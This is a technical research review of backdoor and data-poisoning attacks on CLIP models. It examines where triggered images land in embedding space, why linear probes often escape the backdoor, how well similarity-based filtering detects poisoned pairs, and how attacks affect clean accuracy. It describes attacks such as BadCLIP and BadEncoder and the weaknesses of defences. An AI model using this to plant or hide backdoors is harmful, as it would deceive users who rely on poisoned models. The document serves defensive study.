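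They also trained a version whose prompts were learned and then fixed, so that the trigger could affect only the image side. Across 11 datasets, this attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on the classes used in training and 2.2% of the time on new classes. With prompts that respond to the trigger, the rates were 99.5% and 99.0%. So the image-side shift was enough for the training classes, but the attack worked reliably on new classes only when the text also changed with the trigger.

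This attack has to align triggered images with the target class's text, but their embeddings don't have to be close to those of the class's images. In a plot of ten ImageNet classes, triggered images still grouped by their original class, whereas backdoors in ordinary image classifiers tend to cluster triggered images together. A user who keeps the image encoder but discards the prompt generator is left with an unmodified CLIP.

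### Where triggered images land

Several groups have plotted embeddings to see where triggered images end up after attacks that alter the encoders. Bansal and colleagues took 500 ImageNet photos, added a faint pattern to each, and embedded both versions with a CLIP model they had trained from scratch on poisoned data. The triggered versions formed a cluster far from the clean originals. The plot did not separately mark photos of bananas, the target class, so it doesn't show whether the triggered images were close to them.

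Two later papers also compared triggered images with images of the target class. Both examined Liang and colleagues' attack, which should bring triggered images closest to the target class's images. Sun and colleagues plotted triggered images alongside clean ones from ten classes and found that the triggered images formed a new cluster instead of merging with the target class. They also compared the triggered images directly with text and found them more similar to the target text than to their original text. Kong and colleagues found that triggered images fell inside the target class's decision boundary but remained noticeably apart from its genuine images.

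Kong and colleagues describe a dramatic shift of triggered images toward the target class's region, while Sun and colleagues write that triggered images did not get closer to the target class's images. Their plots cannot settle the disagreement because both used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane that keeps almost no information about large distances. t-SNE converts the distances around each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points on the plane to reproduce those probabilities as well as it can. The probability is near zero for any two distant points, however far apart they are.

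A gap between two clusters in a t-SNE plot is therefore reasonable evidence that the groups don't mix, but the width of the gap and the apparent size of the clusters mean little. Kong and colleagues argue that triggered and genuine images are easy to separate because the gap between them is much larger than the spread within the clean ones. A t-SNE plot can't support that comparison by itself, although their defence, which redraws the boundary between the two groups, does work well.

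Bansal and colleagues also measured how far the trigger moves a photo's embedding. For each photo they calculated $2 - 2\cos$ between the clean and triggered versions, which is the squared distance between two vectors of length one. The average was 1.62 in the poisoned model and 0.4 in a clean one, corresponding to cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.80. In a similar model, Carlini and Terzis had measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between two unrelated clean images. By that standard, the trigger removed most of the resemblance between a photo's clean and triggered versions in the poisoned model. None of these papers reports the equivalent figure for triggered images and real photos of the target class, which is needed to tell how close the two are.

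### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe is a more practical test than a plot because it uses every coordinate of the embedding. If triggered images have moved to where the banana photos are, the probe should label them "banana" too.

Liang and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, training a probe for each backdoored model on 50,000 clean photos and then testing the probe on triggered photos. The table compares the results with zero-shot classification by the same kind of model. Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, SIG adds stripes, and SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image. TrojVQA comes from research on models that answer questions about pictures.

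| Attack | Zero-shot ASR (%) | Linear-probe ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.34 | 0.18 |
| Blended | 97.69 | 0.05 |
| SIG | 80.38 | 0.01 |
| SSBA | 50.28 | 0.02 |
| TrojVQA | 98.21 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 99.14 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would choose "banana" 0.1% of the time. For five of the six attacks, the probe chose it about that often or less, although the same triggers usually produced that label in zero-shot classification. The probes otherwise worked, each classifying about 64% of clean images correctly.

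The reason lies in where each classifier gets its classes. Let $d = \hat{u} - u$ be the shift that the trigger causes in a dog photo's embedding. In zero-shot classification, the shift changes the lead of "banana" over "dog" by

$$(v_{\text{banana}} - v_{\text{dog}})\cdot d,$$

where the $v$'s are text embeddings. A linear probe has a learned weight vector $a$ for each class instead, so the corresponding change is

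$$(a_{\text{banana}} - a_{\text{dog}})\cdot d.$$

Training on poisoned pairs directly increases the similarity between triggered images and the banana captions, so a classifier that uses the embeddings of those captions as its weights inherits the backdoor. The poisoned training does not control how strongly the probe scores triggered images as "banana". The probe's weights are learned later from clean photos, and they reflect the directions in which clean photos of different classes differ. If the trigger pushes images mostly in a direction along which clean photos hardly vary, the probe has learned little about that direction, and the push need not raise the score for "banana".

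This explains why a probe may escape the backdoor, but it doesn't mean that every probe will. Ordinary CLIP training also groups banana photos by pulling each of them toward similar captions, so pulling triggered images toward those captions could place them in the same group. This apparently happens sometimes. In Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning experiments, though not in their backdoor experiments, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was.

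BadCLIP's 99.14% is the strongest evidence that image-side alignment matters, but BadCLIP differs from BadNets in more than its image term. It also has an optimised trigger, a text term and a different way of choosing which images to poison. Liang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time only for zero-shot classification, so the image term's contribution under the probe is unknown. The text term might also help, since clean CLIP may match a patch with the word "banana" because the patch produces some of the same features as real bananas.

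The result is compatible with the separate clusters that Sun and Kong and their colleagues saw. A linear probe divides the embedding space into regions with flat boundaries and assigns each region to a class, including areas that contain none of that class's photos. Triggered images can therefore lie far inside the banana region and still form a separate cluster from the photos of bananas.

Even when the success rate under the probe is low, the probe may still misclassify triggered images. The rate measures only how often the probe predicts "banana", so it does not include a triggered dog photo that is classified as, say, a cat. Such errors seem likely for at least some attacks, because Bansal and colleagues found that triggered embeddings lie far from their originals. The backdoor also remains in the frozen encoder, so zero-shot classification will be as vulnerable as before if someone pairs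 that encoder with CLIP's text encoder again.

### An audit of other uses

*Beyond Native Success*, a study from June 2026, extends this comparison to other uses of CLIP. Researchers usually test a backdoor on the task they designed it for. This study instead freezes each backdoored model and changes only which output the surrounding system uses: the image embedding, the text embedding or the similarity between them. For each combination of model and output, it defines how the trigger enters, what counts as success and, where needed, a clean reference. If the trigger cannot enter, the study records the combination as not applicable rather than safe.

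The main tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a CLIP model with a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32). The target class is "airplane". The table gives success rates for three attacks that modify the image encoder. "Contrastive poisoning" is the plain attack of Carlini and Terzis.

| Attack | Zero-shot (%) | Classifier on frozen image embeddings (%) | Image-text retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
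| BadEncoder | 99.98 | 99.96 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 99.94 | 99.92 | 0.01 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |

Plain poisoning reaches 100% in the middle column, and three repetitions with different random seeds gave nearly the same figure. This conflicts with the linear-probe results on ImageNet, where a plain patch reached 0.18%.

The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so each CIFAR-10 class takes up a much larger part of the embedding space. The image encoders also have different architectures. The fine-tuning data may matter most. The audited models classify about 97% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than this CLIP model does without further training, which suggests that the fine-tuning included CIFAR-10 images. With only ten class texts, contrastive training works much like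 training an ordinary ten-way classifier. It would pull every airplane photo and every triggered image toward the same text, and could well bring the images closer to each other. The web captions in the ImageNet experiments are far more varied, and few of them mention bananas. Running both tests on the same model would show which difference is responsible. Until then, a user can't assume that discarding the text encoder makes a poisoned CLIP model safe.

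The audit also located the backdoors by swapping encoders between clean and poisoned models. For contrastive poisoning, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time with a poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, but only 9.9% of the time with a clean image encoder and a poisoned text encoder, which is chance level for ten classes. Liang and colleagues' attack gave almost the same numbers. Poisoning had moved the embeddings of the trigger images, while the target text's embedding stayed where a clean encoder would put it. Carlini and Terzis had worried that the text encoder might learn the backdoor instead of the image encoder, but this did not happen in these models.

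By contrast, Bai and colleagues' attack succeeded every time when its prompt generator and trigger were both in place. With only one of the two, the success rate was 10%, again chance. This fits a backdoor that works by moving the text embedding toward the image embedding. *Beyond Native Success* also lists a 100% success rate for this attack in the column for classifiers on frozen image embeddings. That is hard to explain, because the attack never changes the image encoder and the trigger fails on its own. The entry most likely comes from the attack's own prompt-based set-up, not from an independent classifier.

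The near-zero retrieval scores also need careful interpretation, because Sun and colleagues found the opposite on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos. When they used triggered images as queries, captions related to the target reached the top ten for 96% of queries with a plain patch, 98% with BadEncoder and 99% with Liang and colleagues' attack. High rates are to be expected, since searching captions with a triggered image is essentially zero-shot classification with a longer list of texts.

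*Beyond Native Success* interprets its retrieval scores as results for searches that start from text. When a user types a clean query, an image trigger can affect the results only if triggered images are among the pictures being searched. The direction of the search could therefore explain why the two studies disagree, though they also use different datasets and definitions of success.

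## When image-text similarity is abnormal

One way to look for a backdoor is to search for image-text pairs that match unusually well or badly, since poisoned pairs can do either. Whether a similarity of 0.27 is abnormal depends on the encoder and on the pairs used for comparison. Here, a similarity is abnormal if it falls outside the range that the same encoder gives to clean pairs of a stated kind.

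### One pair, two encoders

A poisoned pair might combine a dog photo containing the trigger with the caption "a photo of a banana". A defender could score this pair with the backdoored model or with a reference encoder, a CLIP model assumed to be clean. The similarities with that caption might look like this (the numbers are made up but realistic in size).

| Encoder | Dog photo | Dog photo with trigger | Real banana photo |
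|---|---|---|---|
| Reference encoder | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Backdoored model | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The reference encoder has never learned to link the trigger with bananas, so it gives the poisoned pair, a dog photo with the trigger and a banana caption, a similarity of 0.17. That is about what any wrong caption would get and far below the 0.28 of a correctly captioned banana photo. The backdoored model has learned the link and gives the same pair 0.27, which is 0.09 more than the photo gets without the trigger. The pair's similarity is therefore abnormally low under the reference encoder and abnormally high under the backdoored model. However, 0.27 is high only for a dog photo with a banana caption, since a real banana photo scores slightly more.

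In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) added one triggered image to a collection of ImageNet pictures and searched the collection with captions of the target class. They then ranked the triggered image among the genuine target-class images, with 0% as the top and 100% as the bottom. Its average rank was 96% in a clean CLIP model and 9% in a backdoored one.

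The same paper also tested how often a clean model still recognises what a triggered image shows. Clean CLIP classified 62.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. With a visible patch added, it still got 58.3% right, and with a faint blended pattern 54.2%. In the backdoored models, the figures were 10.4% and 1.1%. Whenever the clean model is right, the true class's text has beaten the target text, so for more than half of the images the reference encoder must have preferred the truth. (Accuracy doesn't show by how much.)

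A reference encoder might not give a low score in two situations. The first is a label-consistent attack, where the caption is true and a clean model should not score the pair low. The second is an attack like Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, where the attacker optimizes the trigger on a clean CLIP model to match the target text. If the defender's reference encoder is that model or a closely related one, the trigger could raise its score too. In Zhang, He and colleagues' test, clean CLIP still correctly classified 55.3% of images with BadCLIP's trigger, so the trigger fell far short of controlling the clean model's predictions. However, the attacker may have optimized the trigger on a different version of CLIP, which would make this test an easy case for the defender.

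### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

In CLIP, a similarity of 0.3 is a good match even though the maximum is 1, and it is in line with the average of 0.30 from *Rickrolling the Artist*. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who used CLIP to rate image captions in *CLIPScore*, generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4 and never a negative one.

Part of the reason is the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For OpenAI's CLIP and captioned photos from MSCOCO, the distance was 0.82, which is large given that every embedding lies at a distance of 1 from the origin.

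The size of the gap limits how similar matched pairs can be on average. For two vectors of length one, $u\cdot v = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-v\rVert^2$. The average of a squared distance is never smaller than the square of the average difference, so if $g$ is the length of the gap, then

$$\text{average of } u_i\cdot v_i \;\le\; 1 - \frac{g^2}{2},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of an image and its own caption. With $g = 0.82$, the limit is about 0.66. Real matched pairs average well below that, so the gap explains only some of the shortfall. The rest comes from differences between individual images and their captions.

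*Mind the Gap* traces the separation between image and text embeddings to the model's state before training. A neural network with random weights maps all inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. Training does not bring the cones together. When Liang, Zhang and colleagues shifted the image and text embeddings toward each other, the contrastive loss got worse at CLIP's low temperature, but not at much higher ones.

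A later paper, *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024; the "trigger" is not a backdoor trigger), attributes the gap mainly to an information imbalance, since a short caption leaves out most of what a photo shows. In the paper's controlled experiments, the gap shrank as captions covered more of the image's content. The two explanations are compatible, since the earlier one concerns where the gap starts and this one concerns why training doesn't close it.

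The gap between image and text embeddings describes where training has put ordinary images, but it doesn't prevent a trigger from moving an image out of that region and toward the texts. A similarity of 0.6 between a triggered image and the target text is geometrically possible, and would clearly stand out from clean pairs. Typical similarities also differ between CLIP models, so a fair test uses the same backdoored model to score both the triggered images and the clean baseline.

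### Three baselines

Papers that call the similarity of triggered images high, strong or excessive can mean quite different comparisons:

- **The image's own caption.** The question is whether a triggered dog photo matches "banana" better than the clean photo matches "dog". Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's description of the attacker's goal uses this comparison.
- **Genuine target-class images.** Here the triggered dog photo competes with real banana photos for the same text. If it usually wins, someone who searches a photo collection for bananas will find triggered images near the top.
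- **The clean maximum.** This is the highest similarity that any clean image reaches with any text that describes it. A defender could spot a triggered image above this level without knowing the target class.

Suppose a clean dog photo has a similarity of 0.28 with "dog", real banana photos range from 0.22 to 0.32 with "banana", and the highest similarity for any clean pair is 0.38. A triggered dog photo with a similarity of 0.30 to "banana" scores higher than the clean photo does with "dog" and higher than most banana photos do with "banana", but well below the clean maximum. At 0.25, it would score higher than only some of the banana photos, but the attack could still succeed.

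The wording of the target text also matters. Niu and colleagues attacked CLIP with a visible patch and "ant" as the target class, then tried several kinds of class text. The attack success rate was 98.3% with the usual short template and fell to 82.1% when they replaced the text of every class with the average of several detailed descriptions.

In a label-consistent attack on "banana", the same change cut the success rate from 97.4% to 0.4%, although the model still classified 48% of clean images correctly using the descriptions. The trigger had evidently become tied to something in the short prompts or captions that the detailed descriptions lacked. Image-text similarity measured with one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of similarity measured with another.

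### What researchers have measured

Papers often report attack success rates but rarely give the similarity between triggered images and the target text. The most useful measurements come from Sun and colleagues, who studied a model backdoored with Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, with "mushroom" as the target class. They measured the similarity between triggered images from ten classes and the texts of those same classes. They did the same for adversarial examples made with a single pattern that pushes any image away from its correct text without aiming at a particular wrong one.

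The table gives the ranges for the nine classes other than mushroom. The original values appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100, so they are divided by 100 here.

| Images | Similarity with target text | Similarity with own class's text | Best similarity with any non-target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 0.232–0.243 | 0.078–0.138 | 0.087–0.138 |
| Adversarial | 0.207–0.223 | 0.052–0.110 | 0.083–0.110 |

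Triggered images in this model had similarities of only 0.23 to 0.24 with the target text. That is below the 0.30 average from *Rickrolling the Artist* and far below the 0.4 at the top of the *CLIPScore* range, although those figures come from other models. The model still matched them to the target text because the other texts were much less similar. The target text led the best rival by 0.10 to 0.15, which at a temperature of 0.01 gives it more than 99.9% of the probability among the ten texts. At about this margin, the contrastive loss should also have little pull left, according to the earlier calculation for batches of 128, the size Sun and colleagues used. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, some rival texts would probably come closer.

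The low similarities may be stranger than the high ones, because 0.08 to 0.14 is very little for an image and the name of what it shows. Yet in seven of the nine classes, the true class still had the second-highest similarity, after "mushroom". Some of the original content therefore survived the trigger, at least in this model.

The comparison includes no clean images, so one can't tell how much of the low similarity comes from the trigger and how much from a model that gives low scores in general. The closest substitute is the set of mushroom images with the trigger, which scored 0.251 with the mushroom text. The other triggered images scored within 0.02 of this, but the trigger could have raised or lowered the mushroom images' score too.

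Sun and colleagues also plotted clean, triggered and adversarial images together by their similarity to the original class and to the target text. Both axes are labelled from 0.05 to 0.30. This is a rough guide, but it suggests that no triggered image scored far beyond the scale that also fits the clean ones.

An image's closeness to the target text does not prove that it contains a trigger. The adversarial examples contained no trigger, but their similarity to the target text was within about 0.03 of that of the triggered images.

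Triggered images were again not close to the target class's own images, despite similar scores with the text. For three attacks and two types of image encoder, Sun and colleagues counted how often triggered images were nearest to the target class in the encoder's output. The share was either 0% or 0.1%. The p-values, 1.0 and 0.632, are what a test of 1,000 images would give if chance alone put one in a thousand nearest to the target class. These counts are better evidence than the t-SNE plots, and they support the researchers' view that triggered images form their own group.

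The ranking experiment by Zhang, He and colleagues comes closer to a proper comparison with genuine target-class images, because it used the same backdoored model and captions for triggered and genuine images. The triggered image's average rank was 9%, so it scored higher than about nine in ten genuine images. That is unusually high for an image of something else, and high even for a real member of the class. It is still within the natural range, because on average some genuine images ranked above it.

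Several details limit what one can conclude from that rank:

- The experiment added a single triggered image, and the reported percentages would fit a test with as few as 75 captions.
- An average can hide a lot of variation. The triggered image was among the ten best matches for 75% of the captions, so for the other quarter it did noticeably worse.
- Each caption described one particular picture. A genuine image of the same class could lose simply because it showed a different scene.
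- A rank doesn't give the size of the difference. The triggered image could have been ahead of most genuine images by 0.001 or by 0.1.

Niu and colleagues looked instead at how image-text similarity responds to changes in the text. They compared each image with detailed descriptions of every class, and then with class names followed by an unrelated sentence. The similarities changed clearly for clean images, but much less for triggered ones. Their plots of these similarities have no axes, so they don't show absolute values.

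Their measure also sums the differences over all classes. On ImageNet, the target text contributes only one of the 1,000 terms, so the sum mostly reflects how triggered images relate to the other 999 texts. This is why the sum can stay almost the same even in a model where new wording makes the attack fail. This explanation also fits Sun and colleagues' numbers, in which similarities with non-target texts were uniformly low.

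None of these studies establishes whether triggered images exceed the natural range of similarity. Sun and colleagues report similarities that look ordinary, but without a clean baseline for comparison. Zhang, He and colleagues include a baseline in their ranking but don't report the similarities themselves. Together, the results suggest that triggered images can score higher than most real images of the target class without reaching a similarity that would be impossible for a clean pair. A direct test would use one backdoored model to score clean target-class images and triggered images against the same text, then report both distributions and the highest scores of correctly captioned images from other classes.

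Measuring image-text similarity would be especially informative for BadCLIP++, because its cosine term should produce excessive similarity if any attack does. Sun and colleagues didn't test that prediction, because they measured the original BadCLIP, which trains the model with the ordinary contrastive loss.

### A survey's claim about CleanCLIP

The literature sometimes treats abnormal image-text similarity as an established sign of poisoning. Kuniyilh and Machacy write in their January 2026 survey, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, that poisoned pairs tend to show "unusually strong cross-modal similarity" compared with clean ones. They call this the key observation behind CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues' defence. According to the survey, CleanCLIP flags pairs whose similarity departs from the expected distribution, then reduces their influence during training.

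In the CleanCLIP paper, Bansal and colleagues instead fine-tune an already poisoned model on clean image-text pairs, using 100,000 pairs in the main experiments. Their loss is a weighted sum of the usual contrastive loss and a second term, which makes each image similar to an altered copy of itself and does the same for each text, without comparing images with texts. The method has no similarity filter and does not need one, because the fine-tuning data contain no poisoned pairs.

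The survey also describes the defence as applied during pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried pretraining with their combined loss on poisoned data, but it mostly failed. The attack success rate was still 91% for a visible patch and 99% for a blended pattern.

The closest match to the survey's description is Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a competing method that Bansal and colleagues tested for comparison. ABL tries to identify poisoned examples during training and then make the model unlearn them. It found 65% of the 1,500 poisoned pairs with a visible patch and 54% of those with a blended pattern. In the label-consistent attack, where the captions are true, it found three of the 1,500. Even if the survey had this method in mind, the results would be weak evidence that poisoned pairs are easy to tell apart.

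Kuniyilh and Machacy are wrong about CleanCLIP but could still be right about similarity. However, they report no measurements of it and don't specify which encoder should be used to measure it. Their explanation is that the contrastive objective binds the trigger tightly to the target concept, which only makes sense for the model trained on the poisoned data. For that model, the ranking experiment gives their claim some support, while Sun and colleagues' numbers give it little. For a reference encoder, the opposite of their claim is usually true. A defender who scored a dataset with a clean CLIP model and discarded the pairs with the highest similarity would remove the best-captioned photos and keep most of the poisoned ones.

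## What the alignment does to performance on clean inputs

Papers on CLIP backdoors usually take it for granted that the attack leaves clean performance alone. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy write that the model's behaviour on clean images "remains unaffected", and the survey by Kuniyilh and Machacy rates the drop in clean accuracy as negligible. This is a little surprising. Training that drags photos of dogs toward the word "banana" sounds as though it should damage something, and the argument that it does has four steps:

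1. The alignment objective changes weights that clean inputs also use.
2. Those changes distort the embeddings of clean images, or the embedding of the target text itself.
3. The distortion makes the model worse at its ordinary work.
4. Standard tests would show it.

If all four steps hold, backdoored models should do noticeably worse on ordinary benchmarks, but most of them lose about a point, so at least one step is probably weak. Which step it is matters to people who use the model on ordinary photos. They have little to worry about if clean embeddings hardly move, but if the embeddings do move and the benchmarks don't detect it, they have a problem that nobody has measured.

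### Shared weights

An image encoder passes a clean photo and its triggered copy through the same layers, so the weights an attacker changes in training are also used to process clean photos.

That doesn't mean the change affects both kinds of image equally. An encoder has millions of weights, and some changes to them alter the response to one pattern while leaving almost everything else as it was. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested whether CLIP backdoors are like this. They write the weights of a backdoored model as

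$$\theta_b = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau_c + \tau_t,$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the original weights, $\tau_c$ is what the model learned from clean images and $\tau_t$ is what it learned about the trigger. They call the two parts disentangled if the model treats clean images as though only $\tau_c$ had changed, and triggered images as though only $\tau_t$ had.

To estimate $\tau_t$, they briefly trained the backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered images labelled with the target class, and took the resulting change in weights as the trigger's direction. They scaled this direction until subtracting it brought the attack success rate to zero, and assigned the rest of the original weight change to $\tau_c$. Then they built models with one or both parts, in varying amounts, and counted how often the models' predictions disagreed. Disagreement was low over a wide range of amounts, so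 adding more or less of the trigger direction had little effect on how the model labelled clean images.

This makes it much less certain that shared weights lead to distorted embeddings. But the test counts only changed labels, and an embedding can move without changing its label. The separation was also imperfect, since subtracting the trigger direction lowered clean accuracy by a few points. Finally, Abdelraheem and colleagues froze the text encoder, so the target text's embedding could not move.

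### The target text's own embedding

When the attacker trains both encoders, the target class's text embeddings are the part of the model most vulnerable to distortion, because each poisoned pair also pulls a caption about bananas toward a triggered photo of something else. Genuine banana pairs counteract this, but there may not be many of them.

For their mushroom attack, Sun and colleagues collected 131 captions about mushrooms from CC3M and assigned them at random to roughly 1,500 poisoned images. If the data contained about 131 genuine mushroom pairs, mushroom captions appeared with triggered images more than ten times as often as with mushrooms.

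It would be hard to design better conditions for corrupting a word, but there are also reasons to expect limited damage. The pull of the contrastive loss fades once the triggered images clearly match the target text, and the other 99.7% of the pairs keep training the model on correct captions. (The extra cosine term in BadCLIP++ doesn't fade in this way, so it is the more worrying case.)

The encoder swaps in *Beyond Native Success* come closest to a measurement. They showed that the attacks did not need the poisoned text encoder, but poisoning could still have moved the target text's embedding. Comparing that embedding before and after poisoning would be easy, and comparing the clean accuracy of the swapped models would show whether any movement affected clean performance. Sun and colleagues' defence penalises excessive shift toward the target text, but the penalty applies to a trigger that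 the defender reconstructs, so it is not evidence that backdoored models suffer from such a shift.

### Accuracy before and after an attack

Liang and colleagues compared OpenAI's original CLIP with versions carrying different backdoors. The middle column shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with no defence. The last column shows accuracy after they fine-tuned every model, including the original, on 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M.

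| Model | CA (%) | CA after clean fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.69 | 55.38 |
| Blended | 59.56 | 54.18 |
| BadCLIP, text term alone | 58.94 | not given |
| SIG | 58.87 | 55.00 |
| BadNets | 58.69 | 54.16 |
| BadCLIP | 58.60 | 54.50 |
| TrojVQA | 58.60 | 53.97 |
| SSBA | 58.48 | 54.73 |
| mmPoison | 57.98 | 53.07 |

Every attacked model scored between 0.13 and 1.71 points below the original. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy near 59% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the drop for Blended is too small to distinguish from sampling error. A drop of a full point is too large for the choice of test images to explain, though something in the training other than the backdoor could still have caused it.

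An attack's success rate does not seem to explain how much accuracy the model loses on clean inputs. The data-poisoning attack mmPoison reduced accuracy the most, even though it succeeded only 0.16% of the time in this test. SSBA succeeded only half the time but reduced accuracy more than BadNets, which succeeded 96% of the time. Blended succeeded 98% of the time and reduced accuracy very little.

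BadCLIP's result for the text term alone also fits poorly with the argument that alignment does harm. With a trigger optimised only to match text about bananas, the model scored 58.94%, slightly above the 58.69% for an ordinary patch. This would fit Liang and colleagues' reasoning that a trigger already close to the target text requires smaller changes to the weights. But adding the image term lowered the score to 57.89%, and then choosing the poisoned images differently raised it to 58.60%. With only one figure per variant, differences this small are weak evidence about the effect of alignment.

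In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) used several triggers to poison CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, and their results are also mixed. The model with the weakest backdoor, which succeeded 51% of the time, had the lowest clean accuracy, at 58.6%. Models with backdoor success rates above 99% had clean accuracies between 58.9% and 59.8%.

Researchers also describe the same drop in accuracy in different ways. Bansal and colleagues wrote that their attack worked "without reducing the zero-shot accuracy", although accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4% in their experiment. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the same 58.4% for the poisoned model but calls the decrease marginal.

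### The missing control

The 59.69% in the table is the accuracy of CLIP exactly as OpenAI released it. Before testing the attacked models, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned them for ten passes over 500,000 pairs from CC3M. The original model had no such training, so the comparison mixes two effects. Write $A$ for accuracy, and let the control be a model that gets the same fine-tuning with no poison in it. Then

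$$A_{\text{poisoned}} - A_{\text{original}} = (A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{original}}) + (A_{\text{poisoned}} - A_{\text{control}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning, and the second is the effect of the backdoor. Without the control, we know only their sum.

Fine-tuning on CC3M can evidently lower CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by several points even without a backdoor. In the last column of the table, the original CLIP model fell from 59.69% to 55.38% after training on clean pairs alone. That loss of 4.3 points is over four times the loss for BadNets. The two rounds of fine-tuning used different amounts of data and perhaps different settings, so we can't simply subtract one loss from the other.

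In the last column, every model had the same clean fine-tuning, and the attacked models ended up 0.4 to 2.3 points below the original. This comparison still doesn't control for the total amount of fine-tuning, because the attacked models had already been through the poisoned round.

Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy. Abdelraheem and colleagues started from a model that scored 59.6% on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet's own training images, 3% of them poisoned. The backdoored models scored 67.2% to 67.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 62.5% to about 89%. Comparing a model before and after poisoned fine-tuning doesn't separate the backdoor's effect from that of the fine-tuning, so the one-point loss in Liang and colleagues' table can't be attributed to the backdoor on that basis alone.

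The choice of fine-tuning recipe can change clean accuracy by about as much as the backdoor supposedly reduces it. Singh and colleagues poisoned the ResNet-50 version of CLIP with seven triggers and got clean accuracies of 56.9% to 57.7%. The BadCLIP model they downloaded from Liang and colleagues scored 58.6%.

A proper control would be the same model, fine-tuned in the same way on the same 500,000 pairs, but with the 1,500 that the attacker would have altered left in their original form. Training it, preferably several times with different random seeds, would take little compute by the standards of this research. The main comparisons by Liang, Singh, Abdelraheem and their respective colleagues don't include such a control, and Sun and colleagues' main results don't include any clean model.

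Liang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pairs from 75 to 3,000 while keeping the model and dataset size fixed. With 75 pairs, only 0.015% of the data is poisoned, so that model is nearly a clean control. As the number of poisoned pairs increased, the attack success rate rose steeply while clean accuracy stayed roughly level. If the backdoor itself reduced clean accuracy, accuracy should have fallen as the backdoor got stronger. However, Liang and colleagues plotted the results on a scale from 0 to 100%, where a loss of half a point would be invisible.

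The other evidence comes from models trained from scratch. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) compares CLIP models trained on poisoned data with models trained on the same data after a filter had removed suspected poison. For eight kinds of attack, one can compare the two directly:

| Attack | CA, poisoned data (%) | CA, filtered data (%) |
|---|---|---|
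| Patch | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Clean label | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| Nashville | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| WaNet | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Blend | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| MT-S | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| MT-M | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| TDPA | 16.8 | 16.3 |

The backdoors succeeded 75% to 100% of the time in models trained on the poisoned data, and filtering the data brought the rate below 1% for six of the eight. Yet the poisoned models were more accurate on clean images than the filtered models in five of the eight comparisons, and averaged 16.7% against 16.4%. The filter may have removed good pairs along with the bad, which would slightly reduce the filtered models' accuracy. The models are also weak, and a model that gets five in six images wrong may have less accuracy to lose. Even so, these results show no sign of a general loss in clean accuracy. Carlini and Terzis likewise found no significant loss when they trained poisoned models from scratch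 in 2021.

These results suggest that ordinary poisoned pairs lower CLIP's overall accuracy by well under a percentage point, if at all. Most or all of the usual one-point drop probably comes from fine-tuning on CC3M.

### One attack, two benchmarks

BadEncoder seems to be an exception. Sun and colleagues tested six attacks, with no defense applied, on ImageNet and on MSCOCO, where they counted how often an image's correct caption was among its top ten matches.

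| Attack | ImageNet CA (%) | COCO retrieval, top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.21 | 69.94 |
| Blended | 58.74 | 71.20 |
| SIG | 58.30 | 70.28 |
| WaNet | 58.64 | 71.16 |
| BadEncoder | 53.10 | 72.07 |
| BadCLIP | 58.32 | 71.32 |

BadEncoder scores more than 5 points below the others on ImageNet, a gap too large to dismiss, but it has the highest score on COCO. Depending on which dataset is used, it would therefore appear to be either the most or the least damaging attack.

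Five of the attacks fine-tune CLIP on captioned images. BadEncoder instead aligns triggered images with a reference photo, so its lower accuracy on ImageNet can't come from aligning images with text.

It is less clear why the two benchmarks disagree. Small distortions in the embedding may affect ImageNet accuracy more than retrieval, because ImageNet requires the right label to rank first out of 1,000, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog, while retrieval only requires a correct caption to rank in the top ten. It is also possible that BadEncoder did not improve retrieval, and that fine-tuning on CC3M captions made the other five models slightly worse at it. Including a clean model in the table would have helped to decide between these explanations.

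BadEncoder's loss of accuracy on ImageNet was at least partly reversible. Fine-tuning on clean data raised its accuracy to 56.0%, while lowering that of the other five models to about 54%.

### What an average hides

The results so far show no sign of harm in an average over all classes. But the alignment objective concerns only one class, and ImageNet is very poorly suited to detecting damage to a single class.

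Its test set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. Suppose a backdoor ruined CLIP's ability to recognise bananas, so that it got all 50 photos wrong. Even if it had recognised every one of them before, accuracy would fall by

$$\frac{50}{50{,}000} = 0.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

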